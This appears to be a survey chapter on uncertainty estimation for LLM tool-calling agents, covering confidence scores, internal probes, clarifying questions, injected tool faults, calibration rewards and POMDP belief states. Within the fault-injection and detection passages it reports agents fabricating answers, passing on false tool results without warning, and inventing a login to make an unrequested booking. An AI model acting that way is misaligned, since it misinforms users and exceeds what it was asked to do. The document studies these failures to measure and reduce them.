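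Grouping equivalent calls makes samples more useful. Suppose an agent's call is sampled ten times. Seven samples search for Saturday, four with the origin first and three with the date first, and the other three search for Sunday. Comparing the text gives three different calls, and the most common has a 40% share. Parsing each call into a function name and argument values gives two calls, with shares of 70% and 30%. Ye and colleagues found that this kind of grouping consistently improved the sampling methods. Leaving formatting tokens out of the product of token probabilities barely changed its ranking but improved its calibration.

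Scoring each argument separately also helps the agent decide what to ask about. In the example, the airports are nearly certain, but the date has a probability of only 0.5, so the agent can ask about the date. The scores can miss this doubt if the model reasons before it acts. Once it has written "I'll take Saturday", the date token in the call may have a probability near 1, and the doubt is visible only in the reasoning.

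Software can check whether a tool call is valid, but not whether it is right. A date of "2026-13-45" or a missing destination fails a check against the tool's specification, but Sunday's date passes even if the user meant another day. In an example from *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for the area of a triangle, and the only available tool calculates body-mass index. The model calls it anyway and enters the triangle's height as a person's height.

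### Whether to call a tool

*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) introduced UALA, an early method that uses uncertainty to decide when an agent needs a tool. The model first answers a question from memory, and the agent accepts the answer if its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise the agent searches Wikipedia or Google, and in one variant it asks a person if the new answer is still too uncertain. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the model's uncertainty on the questions it answered correctly in a practice set of up to 570. About one correct answer in ten should therefore trigger a needless search, but nothing limits how many wrong answers are accepted.

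The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the number of tool calls in brackets.

| Questions and model | Never search | Always search | UALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ChatGPT | 34.8 | 32.0 (2,114) | 38.2 (403) |
| MMLU, ChatGPT | 69.0 | 55.8 (1,824) | 69.8 (662) |
| MMLU, Llama 2 70B | 64.7 | 30.7 (2,808) | 56.7 (1,354) |

Much of UALA's advantage over constant searching came from avoiding harmful searches. With Llama 2 on MMLU, it still did worse than never searching until Han and colleagues let the agent return to its first answer when a search produced no answer. That change raised the score to 69.8. Verbalized confidence was a poor way to decide when to search. On HotpotQA, raising the confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased tool calls from 97 to 1,109 and lowered accuracy from 37.2% to 34.4%.

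Uncertainty about an answer justifies a tool call only if the tool will help. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compared answers with and without a calculator on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. For Llama 3.2, using the calculator corrected 10 wrong answers and made 219 correct answers wrong. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 called the calculator in almost every case where it could not help, while GPT-5.5 skipped many calls that would have helped. GPT-5.5 also sometimes called the calculator after reporting that it did not need it, so a model's stated need does not reliably predict its behaviour.

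When no available tool fits, a model can be confident and wrong, as in the triangle example. Malagnino and colleagues therefore added a signal for whether the tools fit the request, computed from the model's hidden state (the numbers it calculates internally while processing text). They used contrasts between words such as "irrelevant" and "relevant" to find a direction in the hidden state, then split it into a part that overlaps with uncertainty and a part about whether the tools apply. Their method, T-Lens, adds these two measurements to the average entropy of the model's output. It withholds a call if the sum is higher than the sums for 95% of calls on requests that do need a tool, so it requires no examples of bad calls.

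With 5% of necessary calls blocked, T-Lens stopped 52% of inappropriate calls on BFCL, compared with 35% for entropy alone. Its uncertainty component stopped 42% on its own and its tool-fit component stopped 38%, so combining them helped. On RelyToolBench, which pairs each request with suitable and unsuitable tools, T-Lens stopped 55%. On MetaTool, where the model chooses among plugins, it stopped only 17%. All the tested models were open-weight, with at most 32 billion parameters.

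These figures may seem low next to the AUROCs of nearly 0.8 that Ye and colleagues found because AUROC covers every possible threshold, while an operator who can block only 5% of good calls uses a small part of that range. If the scores of good and bad calls follow bell curves of equal width, a method with an AUROC of 0.80 stops about a third of the bad calls at that 5% limit.

### Which tool to use

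How strongly the model prefers its first-choice tool over the runner-up is a natural signal of confidence in that choice. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) represents each tool by a vector, usually taken from the model's hidden states on example requests for that tool, and measures how closely a new request matches each vector. The gap between the two closest matches tended to be smaller for wrong calls. This gap can be computed before the model writes anything, in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

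Comparing the probabilities of the full tool names ranked errors better on all three models, although the difference was clear for only one. This comparison requires scoring every candidate name, which takes a lot of computation when the tool set is large. The gap's results on BFCL also partly reflect the data, because nearly all errors occurred in tool lists where at least two tools had example requests, and the method handles those lists differently.

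With hundreds of tools, an agent may see only a shortlist that a search step selected. If the right tool is on the shortlist 80% of the time, and the model then picks it 95% of the time, the agent uses the right tool 76% of the time. The model's probabilities describe only its choice within the shortlist. A tool's documentation can also be incomplete or out of date, and the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) lists both problems as causes of confident but invalid calls.

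### Signals from inside the model

Subramani and colleagues developed MICE, a method for estimating confidence in a tool call. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer's hidden state can be converted into words as if it came from the last layer. Early layers produce gibberish, and later ones come closer to the final call. MICE measures how similar each layer's version is to the final call, computes the product of the relevant token probabilities, and gives these numbers to a classifier trained on 1,500 calls with known outcomes.

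The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 750 test requests covering 50 tools. Utility is the average gain per request under the scoring rule above, where never calling a tool earns 0. Histogram recalibration replaces each raw confidence with the success rate of training examples that had similar confidence.

| Confidence estimate | Calibration error | Utility, $L=1/9$ | Utility, $L=1$ | Utility, $L=9$ |
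|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw product | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Histogram recalibration | 0.041 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MICE (random forest) | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |

Recalibration and MICE have almost the same calibration error, but only MICE identifies calls worth making when mistakes are heavily penalized. Its gain there is small, at 0.024. The utility of 0.356 in the low-risk column implies that about 42% of the model's calls were correct, so a method that perfectly separated correct calls from incorrect ones would have scored about 0.42 in every column. On tools absent from its training data, MICE did no better than recalibration.

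In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on only the last layer's values at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket. They report accuracies of 86%, 73% and 74% for three models. For the third, Qwen 7B, 83% of the calls were correct, so labelling every call correct would have been more accurate. The classifier caught 53% to 62% of wrong calls, and for Qwen two thirds of the calls it flagged were actually correct. Checking agreement across three samples caught 79% of gpt-oss-20b's wrong calls without flagging any correct ones, but the classifier has the advantage of needing no extra model calls.

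Wrong tool calls may also be easier to detect from layers before the last one. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers, called probes, on layers throughout 18 models. They analysed only models that got more than 80% of calls right. Most probes had AUROCs above 0.80, and the best layers were in the middle or towards the end. Average token probability had an AUROC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion. For many models, the probes' AUROCs stayed above 0.75 on kinds of error absent from the probes' training data, such as invented tool names after training on wrong values. Each model had at most 45 errors in its test set, so the results for individual models are imprecise.

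Probes for tool use date back at least to ProbeCal, a method from 2024. According to Bouchard and Chauhan, it calibrates agents using probes and records of executed calls. All probes need access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

### Asking about missing arguments

Sometimes the model lacks the value of an argument because the user never gave it. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) calculates confidence from the tool's specification instead of the model's probabilities. A language model proposes candidate calls and marks any arguments whose values are unknown. An argument has certainty 1 if the call specifies it. Otherwise, its certainty is $1/n$ if it has $n$ possible values, or a tiny fixed value if the number of possible values is unlimited. The belief in a candidate call, $\pi(c)$, is proportional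 to the product of its arguments' certainties.

Suppose the customer has left open the day (Saturday or Sunday) and the cabin (basic economy, economy or business). There are six possible calls, each with a belief of 1/6. The value of a question $q$ is how much the answer $r$ would raise the belief in the best call, on average:

$$\text{EVPI}(q)=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_c \pi(c\mid q,r)\Big]-\max_c \pi(c)$$

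Asking about the day leaves three possible calls with a belief of 1/3 each, so the question has an expected value of perfect information (EVPI) of 1/6. Asking about the cabin leaves two with a belief of 1/2 each, for an EVPI of 1/3. The agent subtracts a penalty of 0.5 for each earlier question about the same argument and asks the question with the highest net value. It acts once that value falls below a tenth of its belief in the best call, once it is certain enough of a call, or once it reaches its question limit.

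The agent would ask about the cabin here only because the cabin has more options, although flying on the wrong day may be worse than flying in the wrong cabin. The rule ignores this difference because it gives every fully correct call the same value and every other call none. Suri and colleagues say their approach cleanly separates what the user wants from what the model predicts, but the separation depends on the model marking what it does not know. If the model fills in Saturday without marking the date as unknown, the date has certainty 1 and the agent has no reason to ask about it.

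They compared their agent, SAGE, with other prompting methods on ClarifyBench, a new set of requests about documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. A language model played the user. The table gives the percentage of calls in which GPT-4o filled in the right arguments, with the average number of questions in brackets.

| Requests | Basic agent that can ask | Agent prompted with tool specifications | SAGE |
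|---|---|---|---|
| 213 ambiguous | 42.9 (2.68) | 55.7 (2.56) | 59.7 (1.39) |
| 241 explicit | 61.2 (2.15) | 68.1 (2.10) | 71.7 (1.08) |
| 198 infeasible | 58.9 (2.21) | 61.5 (2.03) | 67.3 (1.26) |

The claimed improvement of 7% to 39% on ambiguous requests is relative, and equals 4 to 17 percentage points. If the reported spread of more than 20 points describes variation between tasks, the 4-point gain is less than two standard errors. The drop in the number of questions asked is larger and more convincing, though SAGE still asked roughly one question per explicit request, even though those requests had no missing information.

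*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained on the outcomes of alternative actions tried from the same saved state. On ToolSandbox, a simulated personal assistant, the controller's overall score was 0.15 higher than that of a rule adapted from SAGE. The comparison did not include the complete SAGE system.

A simpler check can catch some invented values. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a detector that flags any call that uses a function missing from the initial tool set or an argument value that the model was never given. In one example, when a required function was unavailable, the agent invented a login and then made a booking that nobody had requested. For the airline, such a check would have to allow values that the agent can infer, such as the full date when a customer says only "Saturday".

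### Training and testing for calibrated calls

Most tool benchmarks cannot show whether such methods improve confidence, because they score only correctness.

| Benchmark | What it scores |
|---|---|
| BFCL | Correct calls, and no call when no function fits |
| When2Call | The choice between answering, calling, asking and admitting that the tools are unsuitable |
| ToolSandbox | Completion of tasks over several turns |
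| ClarifyBench | Correct tools and arguments, and the number of questions |
| Ye and colleagues' version of BFCL | How well confidence separates correct from incorrect calls |
| Subramani and colleagues' tool-calling utility | Calibration and the value of decisions based on confidence |

Suri and colleagues also used their belief scores to train models on When2Call. They multiplied the reward for a call by the belief in it, and the reward for a question by one minus that belief. The accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters rose from 36.5% to 55.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 65.2% with the weighted reward. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 36.7% to 45.1% and 62.9%, respectively. These figures are from the best of three runs, with the models answering freely. When the evaluation was instead based on comparing the probabilities the models assigned to fixed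 options, the weighted reward did slightly worse than the ordinary one for both model sizes.

The weighted reward does not directly train calibration. Before weighting, a call with the right tool and wrong arguments earned up to 4.25 points, compared with 4.5 for a fully correct call. Weighting multiplies both by the belief, so a confident call with the wrong date earns more than a hesitant call with the same mistake. A reward based on the Brier score would instead penalise confidence in wrong calls.

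*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) trained agents with a reward that strictly separates the incentives for correct and incorrect predictions. Calibration error fell significantly while task performance stayed competitive, and the improvement carried over from a local simulation to noisier real-world interfaces. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead rewards clarifying questions according to how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, because models trained without this reward tend to ask safe, generic questions that reveal little.

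## Uncertainty from tool outputs and environment feedback

An agent can call the right tool with the right arguments and still give a wrong answer because the tool returned wrong data. Suppose an airline's database lists a Saturday flight at $180 when the real fare is $240. The agent reports $180 with a token probability near 1, and gives the same fare in all ten sampled replies. Token probability and agreement between samples measure how reliably the model reads the record, so they don't reveal an error in the record itself.

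| Problem | Example | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | The fare search times out | An error message |
| Silent wrong result | The database lists the wrong fare | A normal fare |
| Incomplete result | The search returns 10 of 25 flights | A normal but shorter list |
| Conflicting sources | The search says $180 and the payment page says $240 | Two normal fares, if it checks both |
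| Changed environment | The fare rises between search and payment | A fare that was right a minute ago |

*Tools Fail* (2024) introduced the term "silent" for tool errors that come without a signal. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the scientific tools in the ToolUniverse collection, attributes these errors to the whole chain of agent, wrapper code, interface and tool, rather than to the tool alone. For example, a wrapper that passes on only the first page of results makes a correct database look incomplete.

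### Adding the tool's uncertainty to the model's

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, treat the model and the tool as one system. The model turns a request $x$ into a tool call $a$, the tool returns $z$, and the model writes the answer $y$:

$$p(y,z,a\mid x)=p(y\mid z,x)\,p(z\mid a)\,p(a\mid x)$$

This assumes that the call affects the answer only through the tool's output. The uncertainty of the answer is then

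$$H(y\mid x)=H(y\mid z,x)+H(z\mid a)+H(a\mid x)-H(z\mid y,a)-H(a\mid x,y)$$

The first three terms measure, respectively, the uncertainty in the model's answer once it has the tool's output, in that output, and in the tool call. The second term has to come from the tool, for example from a classifier that reports probabilities. The last two terms remove uncertainty that does not affect the answer, but they are impractical to compute because they require summing over every text the model could have written. (Strictly, the fourth term should also depend on $x$.)

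Lymperopoulos and Sarathy therefore drop the last three terms, which they call the strong tool approximation:

$$\text{STA}(x)=H(y\mid z,x)+H(z\mid a)$$

This approximation is accurate if the answer reveals what the tool returned and the request already determines the tool call. The first condition can easily fail. If a tool is equally likely to report $180 or $190 and the customer asks only whether any flight costs less than $200, the answer is yes either way, but the approximation still gives 1 bit of uncertainty.

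Now suppose a customer asks whether they will make a tight connection. The agent calls a tool that predicts yes or no, gives its prediction a probability of 80%, and is right that often. If the agent always reports the prediction correctly, the model's own entropy is 0 bits. The tool's is

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8-0.2\log_2 0.2\approx0.72\text{ bits}$$

The total entropy is 0.72 bits, and the answer is right 80% of the time. A score based only on the model's reading would show complete certainty. If the agent also misreports the prediction 5% of the time, the answer is right 77% of the time and its true entropy is 0.78 bits. The approximation overestimates this as 1.01 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no answer, because the answer no longer reveals exactly what the tool returned.

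A fare database reports no probabilities and returns the same fare every time for the same query, so the entropy of its output is zero even if one record in five is wrong. The airline would have to measure the error rate of such a tool by checking its output against trusted records.

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tested the method on questions that required classifying irises from petal measurements or diagnosing diabetes from patient data. They also tested it on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, where the tool was a retriever that chose one of five Wikipedia passages. The table gives AUROC averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with semantic entropy as the measure of the model's uncertainty.

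| Task | Final answer only | Tool only | Both (STA) | Full formula, last terms estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irises | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.66 | – |

Most of the predictive power came from the tool's entropy, which the test's design guaranteed would be useful. The tool was a lookup-table classifier that chose a class at random for half the questions and strongly favoured the right class for the other half, so its entropy identified the unreliable answers. Real tools rarely report their reliability so accurately. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy also expect the approximation to get worse over several rounds of calls, as early errors accumulate.

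### Search, code and stated confidence

Many agents have no such formula and state a confidence instead. *The Confidence Dichotomy* examined how tools change stated confidence in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one with no tool, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained to use a tool through reinforcement learning. The table gives each version's average confidence on questions that all three got wrong, with its overall accuracy in brackets.

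| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 0.879 (16%) | 0.901 (34%) | 0.948 (43%) |
| HotpotQA | search | 0.859 (19%) | 0.911 (22%) | 0.967 (27%) |
| AIME 2024 | code | 0.968 (12%) | 0.915 (4%) | 0.868 (18%) |
| AIME 2025 | code | 0.968 (16%) | 0.904 (6%) | 0.879 (20%) |
| MATH-500 | code | 0.971 (63%) | 0.913 (49%) | 0.890 (77%) |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, while code execution lowered it. The proposed explanation is that the two tools give different feedback. Faulty code often crashes, which signals an error to the agent. A search nearly always returns something, and the agent may treat finding text as finding the answer, especially if the text repeats words from the question.

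The explanation is plausible, but the comparison also switches from trivia questions to mathematics problems. Confidence in the mathematics answers began at 0.97, so it had little room to rise. Prompting the model to use code also lowered its accuracy, and some of the fall in confidence may come from the model's difficulty using the tool. Even after training, the code agent was nearly 90% confident in its wrong answers.

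### Rewards for honest confidence

The same paper then trained search agents to state a confidence $q$ with each answer. With $o=1$ for a correct answer and $o=0$ for a wrong one, the first reward subtracts a weighted Brier score:

$$R=o-\lambda(q-o)^2$$

With $\lambda=1$, an answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong. An honest agent with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average by trying, so it has little reason to try rather than give up. With $\lambda=1/3$, it earns 0.07 on average by trying.

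The second design, the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR), gives

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if correct}\\ -\beta_2q^2 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

Every correct answer now earns at least 1, and every wrong answer earns at most 0. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B. The agent was trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but not on SimpleQA-verified.

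| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Brier, $\lambda=1$ | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Brier, $\lambda=1/3$ | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| MSCR | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

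With $\lambda=1$, the agent had excellent calibration but about half the accuracy on Natural Questions. It seemed to have learned to give up on hard questions. MSCR maintained accuracy and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA-verified by 68%, while temperature scaling reduced ECE only to 0.583.

The paper credits the strict separation between rewards for correct and wrong answers, but the Brier reward with $\lambda=1/3$ has it too, since correct answers earn at least 2/3 and wrong ones at most 0. If $\beta_1=\beta_2=\beta$, MSCR is the Brier reward with $\lambda=\beta/(1+\beta)$, multiplied by a constant. If the two weights differ, stating its true chance of success no longer maximizes the agent's expected reward. For example, with $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=2$, an agent that is right half the time earns the most on average by stating 33%.

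The agents trained with MSCR also seem to give mostly extreme confidence scores. Their Brier scores nearly equal their ECEs (both are 0.303 on Natural Questions), which happens when almost every forecast is 0% or 100%. Such forecasts can flag doubtful answers but cannot support a threshold such as 90%.

To test noisier conditions, the paper replaced the Wikipedia copy with live web results from Serper, a commercial service. Accuracy on SimpleQA-verified was 70% to 85% across the three models, and training with MSCR instead of for correctness alone changed it by less than one point. The paper reports that the MSCR agents were again better calibrated. On math problems solved with code, MSCR cut the ECE from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500 but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the harder AIME 2024. All the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

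### Injected tool faults

Several experiments in 2026 deliberately corrupted tool results to test whether agents would notice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injected one fault into each run of 24 multi-turn BFCL tasks with six models. Silent faults changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same partly completed e-commerce task with a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) ran four agents on tasks with real files and databases. The table summarises their results in that order.

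| Tasks | Outcome | No fault | Explicit error | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Agent treats the result as a problem | 27% | 91% | 59% |
| E-commerce | Agent notices and acts on it | – | 47–59% | 21–34% |
| E-commerce | Task succeeds | 72–83% | 51–56% | 28–40% |
| Files and databases | Agent asserts a wrong or unsupported answer | – | 13–15% (access denied) | 38% (partial data) |

The e-commerce test defined noticing more strictly, which may explain its lower rates. It included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than the models in most calibration studies, though newer models have since replaced them. In one example from Kaynar and colleagues, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

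The benchmark can also fail to detect silent faults. In Kraishan's tasks, 60% of runs with a corrupted value ended in the same state as a clean run, but even two clean runs matched each other only 63% of the time. An agent that reads a wrong fare and passes it on misinforms the customer without changing the database. A test that checks only the final database would count that run as a success and penalise a low confidence estimate.

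The same fault can be easier to catch in one run than another. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later calls may reveal the truth in time, too late or never. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving every model the same history up to the fault.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted search results, summaries from another model and code output. Averaged over 14 models, agents repeated a plausible false search result 68% of the time, a false claim in a summary 40% of the time and a wrong number from code 36% of the time. Many had answered correctly without the tool. When agents repeated false content from search or code, they warned the user in only 4.2% of answers. This is the nearest evidence on whether an agent's numerical confidence falls after a fault, which these experiments did not measure.

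When Qwen3-235B repeated a wrong number from code, it still mentioned a conflict in its written reasoning 96% of the time and the correct value 64% of the time. This may help explain two seemingly conflicting results from other experiments. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but Kaynar and colleagues found that removing written reasoning raised the rate of unsupported answers from 17% to 26%. Kraishan counted only doubts that the agent expressed, so doubts left in hidden reasoning did not count.

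The results for code also limit how far the findings of *The Confidence Dichotomy* apply. A crash may warn an agent that something is wrong, but code that runs and prints a wrong number gives no such warning. For six models, Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted such numbers 40% of the time when they came from the tool and 2% of the time when the user supplied them, although the two conditions also differed in whether the agent had the tool.

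Telling the agent how reliable a tool is had little effect. Without a reliability label, six models adopted false search results 75.4% of the time. A label of 0.10 lowered this to 71.5%, and a label of 0.95 lowered it to 73.7%. Developers therefore cannot rely on an agent to make the adjustment in *Tools in the Loop*, even when it is given the tool's error rate, and the surrounding software should calculate it.

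Software can also check the results, though it misses many of the same faults. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes automatic checks that caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as numbers and fields, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared answers with the tool outputs, which cut unsupported answers from 17% to 11% overall. With partial data, the rate fell only from 38% to 32%, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches the tool output.

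### When repeating a call helps

A second tool call is useful only if it could fail independently of the first. Suppose a tool answers yes or no and is right 80% of the time, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The table shows the chance that an answer is right when two calls agree on it.

| Cause of the errors | Chance of being right after two matching answers |
|---|---|
| Independent noise in each call | 94% |
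| A wrong record in 15% of cases, plus independent noise | 83% |
| A wrong record in 20% of cases, no other noise | 80% |

In the first row, both calls are right 64% of the time and both wrong 4%, so 64 of every 68 matches are right. In the last row, the second call only rereads the same record. If two calls disagree, one may have failed, or the fare may have changed between them. Time stamps can help tell these cases apart. Zhang and colleagues left stale values out of their tests because the agent had no dated evidence to recognise them by. The next section covers how to update a belief after each reading.

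In their fault-injection experiments, Kaynar and colleagues let timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear with probability 0.5 on each retry, so three retries would fix 87.5% of them. But partial and malformed data came back with the same damage every time. Agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of runs with such data, so they rarely found out that retrying didn't help.

The e-commerce test was designed so that calling the original tool again would return a clean result. Agents that noticed a silent fault and repeated the call still succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 39% for those that noticed but did not repeat it. Some replaced the recovered value with their own guess or added unsupported claims. Zhang and colleagues also had three models question each result before using it. The models noticed more faults and repeated more calls, but task success rose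 only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

Resampling the model's answer, like repeating a call, can miss an error if every sample depends on the same retrieved text. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, describes a system that was asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the system retrieved material on Ramesses II, from the temple next door, and gave his name in all five samples. Across six sets of questions, all five samples agreed in 42% of the errors made by a system that searched a graph of facts, and in 59% of the errors made with ordinary passage search. These figures are upper limits on how often retrieval caused unanimous errors, since a model can also repeat a mistake despite good evidence.

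Comparing the answer with the retrieved passages caught the Ramesses error. Julka therefore accepted an answer only if the samples agreed, the passages supported it and the graph connected it to the question. Of the accepted answers, 91.9% were correct, compared with 69.7% overall, but the rule accepted only 7.7% of all answers. If a fare is doubtful, the airline's agent would do better to check a source that does not draw on the same database than to repeat the search.

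## Keeping a belief about what the agent cannot see

An agent that finds one fare in the search results and another on the payment page can assign each a probability of being the real one and revise those probabilities as it gathers evidence, instead of choosing between them immediately. A probability distribution over the possible states of the world is called a belief state. The theory of how to update belief states and act on them is decades older than language models. The methods later in this section are meant to provide some of the theory's benefits when its conditions aren't met.

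*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the theory using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In its best-known example, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen first.

| Part of a POMDP | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|
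| States $s$ | The tiger is on the left or on the right |
| Actions $a$ | Open left, open right, listen |
| Transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ | Listening leaves the tiger where it is; opening a door starts a new round with the tiger placed at random |
| Rewards $R(s,a)$ | +10 for the right door, −100 for the tiger's, −1 for listening |
| Observations $o$ | Hearing the tiger on the left or on the right |
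| Observation probabilities $O(s',a,o)$ | Listening gives the correct side 85% of the time |

The agent never sees the state. It has a belief $b(s)$, and after taking action $a$ and observing $o$ it computes a new one:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

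In the tiger problem, only the second part matters, because listening does not move the tiger. If the belief starts at 0.5 for each side, one reading of "left" raises the belief in left to 0.85. A second raises it to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)$, or about 0.97.

The prediction part matters when actions change the state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a corridor of four squares, with a goal it can recognise in the third. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the other three squares, and a move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the wrong way. If the robot tries to move east and doesn't see the goal, its beliefs for squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the same thing happens again, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot can tell that it is probably in square four without having seen the goal.

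If the agent's model of the world is correct, its belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. The agent can then discard the history, which is useful for a language model with a limited context.

### What a reading is worth

If the agent is 85% confident that a door is safe, opening it has an expected reward of $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$. At 97% confidence, the expected reward is about +6.7. The agent should therefore accept the penalty for a second reading, even when it is already 85% confident of where the tiger is.

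The table shows the average result for an agent that listens until one side leads by a given number of readings, then opens the other door and stops.

| Lead required | Belief when opening | Average number of listens | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −45.0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.7 | +4.2 |

The value of information is how much the expected result improves when the agent knows more before acting. Gathering information makes sense only when that improvement exceeds the penalty for gathering it, and extending the lead from three readings to four does not meet that test. Kaelbling and colleagues solved a version in which the game goes on forever and later rewards count for less. Delay does more harm there, and the best rule is to stop at a lead of two. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from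 85% to 65%, the required lead rose to five.

An agent can't find these rules by looking only one step ahead. Suppose it has heard "left" once and must open a door after the next reading. If that reading agrees, the agent opens the door it would have opened anyway. If the reading disagrees, the agent's belief returns to 50% and both doors are equally good. The second reading can't improve the agent's choice, so the reading's value is zero. It has value only if the agent can listen again after a disagreement. Rules that score one question at a time, like the one Suri and colleagues use for tool arguments, miss this kind of value.

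### Why exact planning breaks down

A complete plan has to specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. With three actions and two observations, the tiger problem has 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans, over 14 million four-step plans and about 600 trillion five-step plans. Algorithms can discard most of these early, but Kaelbling and colleagues reported that even theirs became impractical beyond about 15 states or 15 observations, and ten yes-or-no facts about a booking make 1,024 states.

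Exact planning remains hard even with faster computers. Over a fixed number of steps it is PSPACE-hard, which means no efficient algorithm for it is known, and without a limit on the number of steps it is undecidable. Approximate planners handle much larger problems by simulating a sample of possible futures. The next section covers tree search methods that do this.

A more basic problem for language-model agents is that classical methods, as Lin and colleagues point out, assume that the transition and observation probabilities are known and only the state is hidden. An airline's agent has no table of how often a fare search returns a stale price. It may also be unsure whether its own reasoning is correct, and a POMDP has no standard way to represent that uncertainty. Lin and colleagues found few POMDPs in the literature on uncertainty in agents, though they attribute this partly to two research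 communities using different vocabulary.

### Beliefs written in words

Most agents don't keep a separate belief about the hidden state. They read the whole history at each step and leave any estimate of that state implicit, as *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) notes for agents in physical environments. The simplest alternative is to have the model write down its belief.

*ABBEL* (2025) splits each turn into two model calls. In the first, the model receives its previous belief, its last action and the new observation, and writes an updated belief. In the second, it chooses an action from that belief instead of the full history. In Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden five-letter word, the belief might list the letters already ruled out. *PABU* (2026) likewise trains a single model to write a compact belief and act on it.

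A written summary can easily lose the uncertainty. For example, an agent might note that a customer "prefers Saturdays" because they once chose a Saturday flight. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes agents' memory systems in general for this.

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) attaches a certainty word to every statement in the agent's belief, on a seven-point scale from "confirmed" through "possible" to "unknown". One model updates the statements, and a second chooses the action using only the goal, the statements and the latest observation. Reinforcement learning trains both together. The first model earns rewards for statements that are correct and consistent with its earlier ones, and for using the whole range of certainty words.

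Training used text adventures in which the agent explores rooms and handles objects, and testing used those and two other kinds of game. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

| Agent | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, trained to act | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| *PABU* | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| *Agent-BRACE* | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| The same, with only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
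| The same, with the belief model kept fixed | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Plain summary, summarising model kept fixed | 39.4 | 45.3 |

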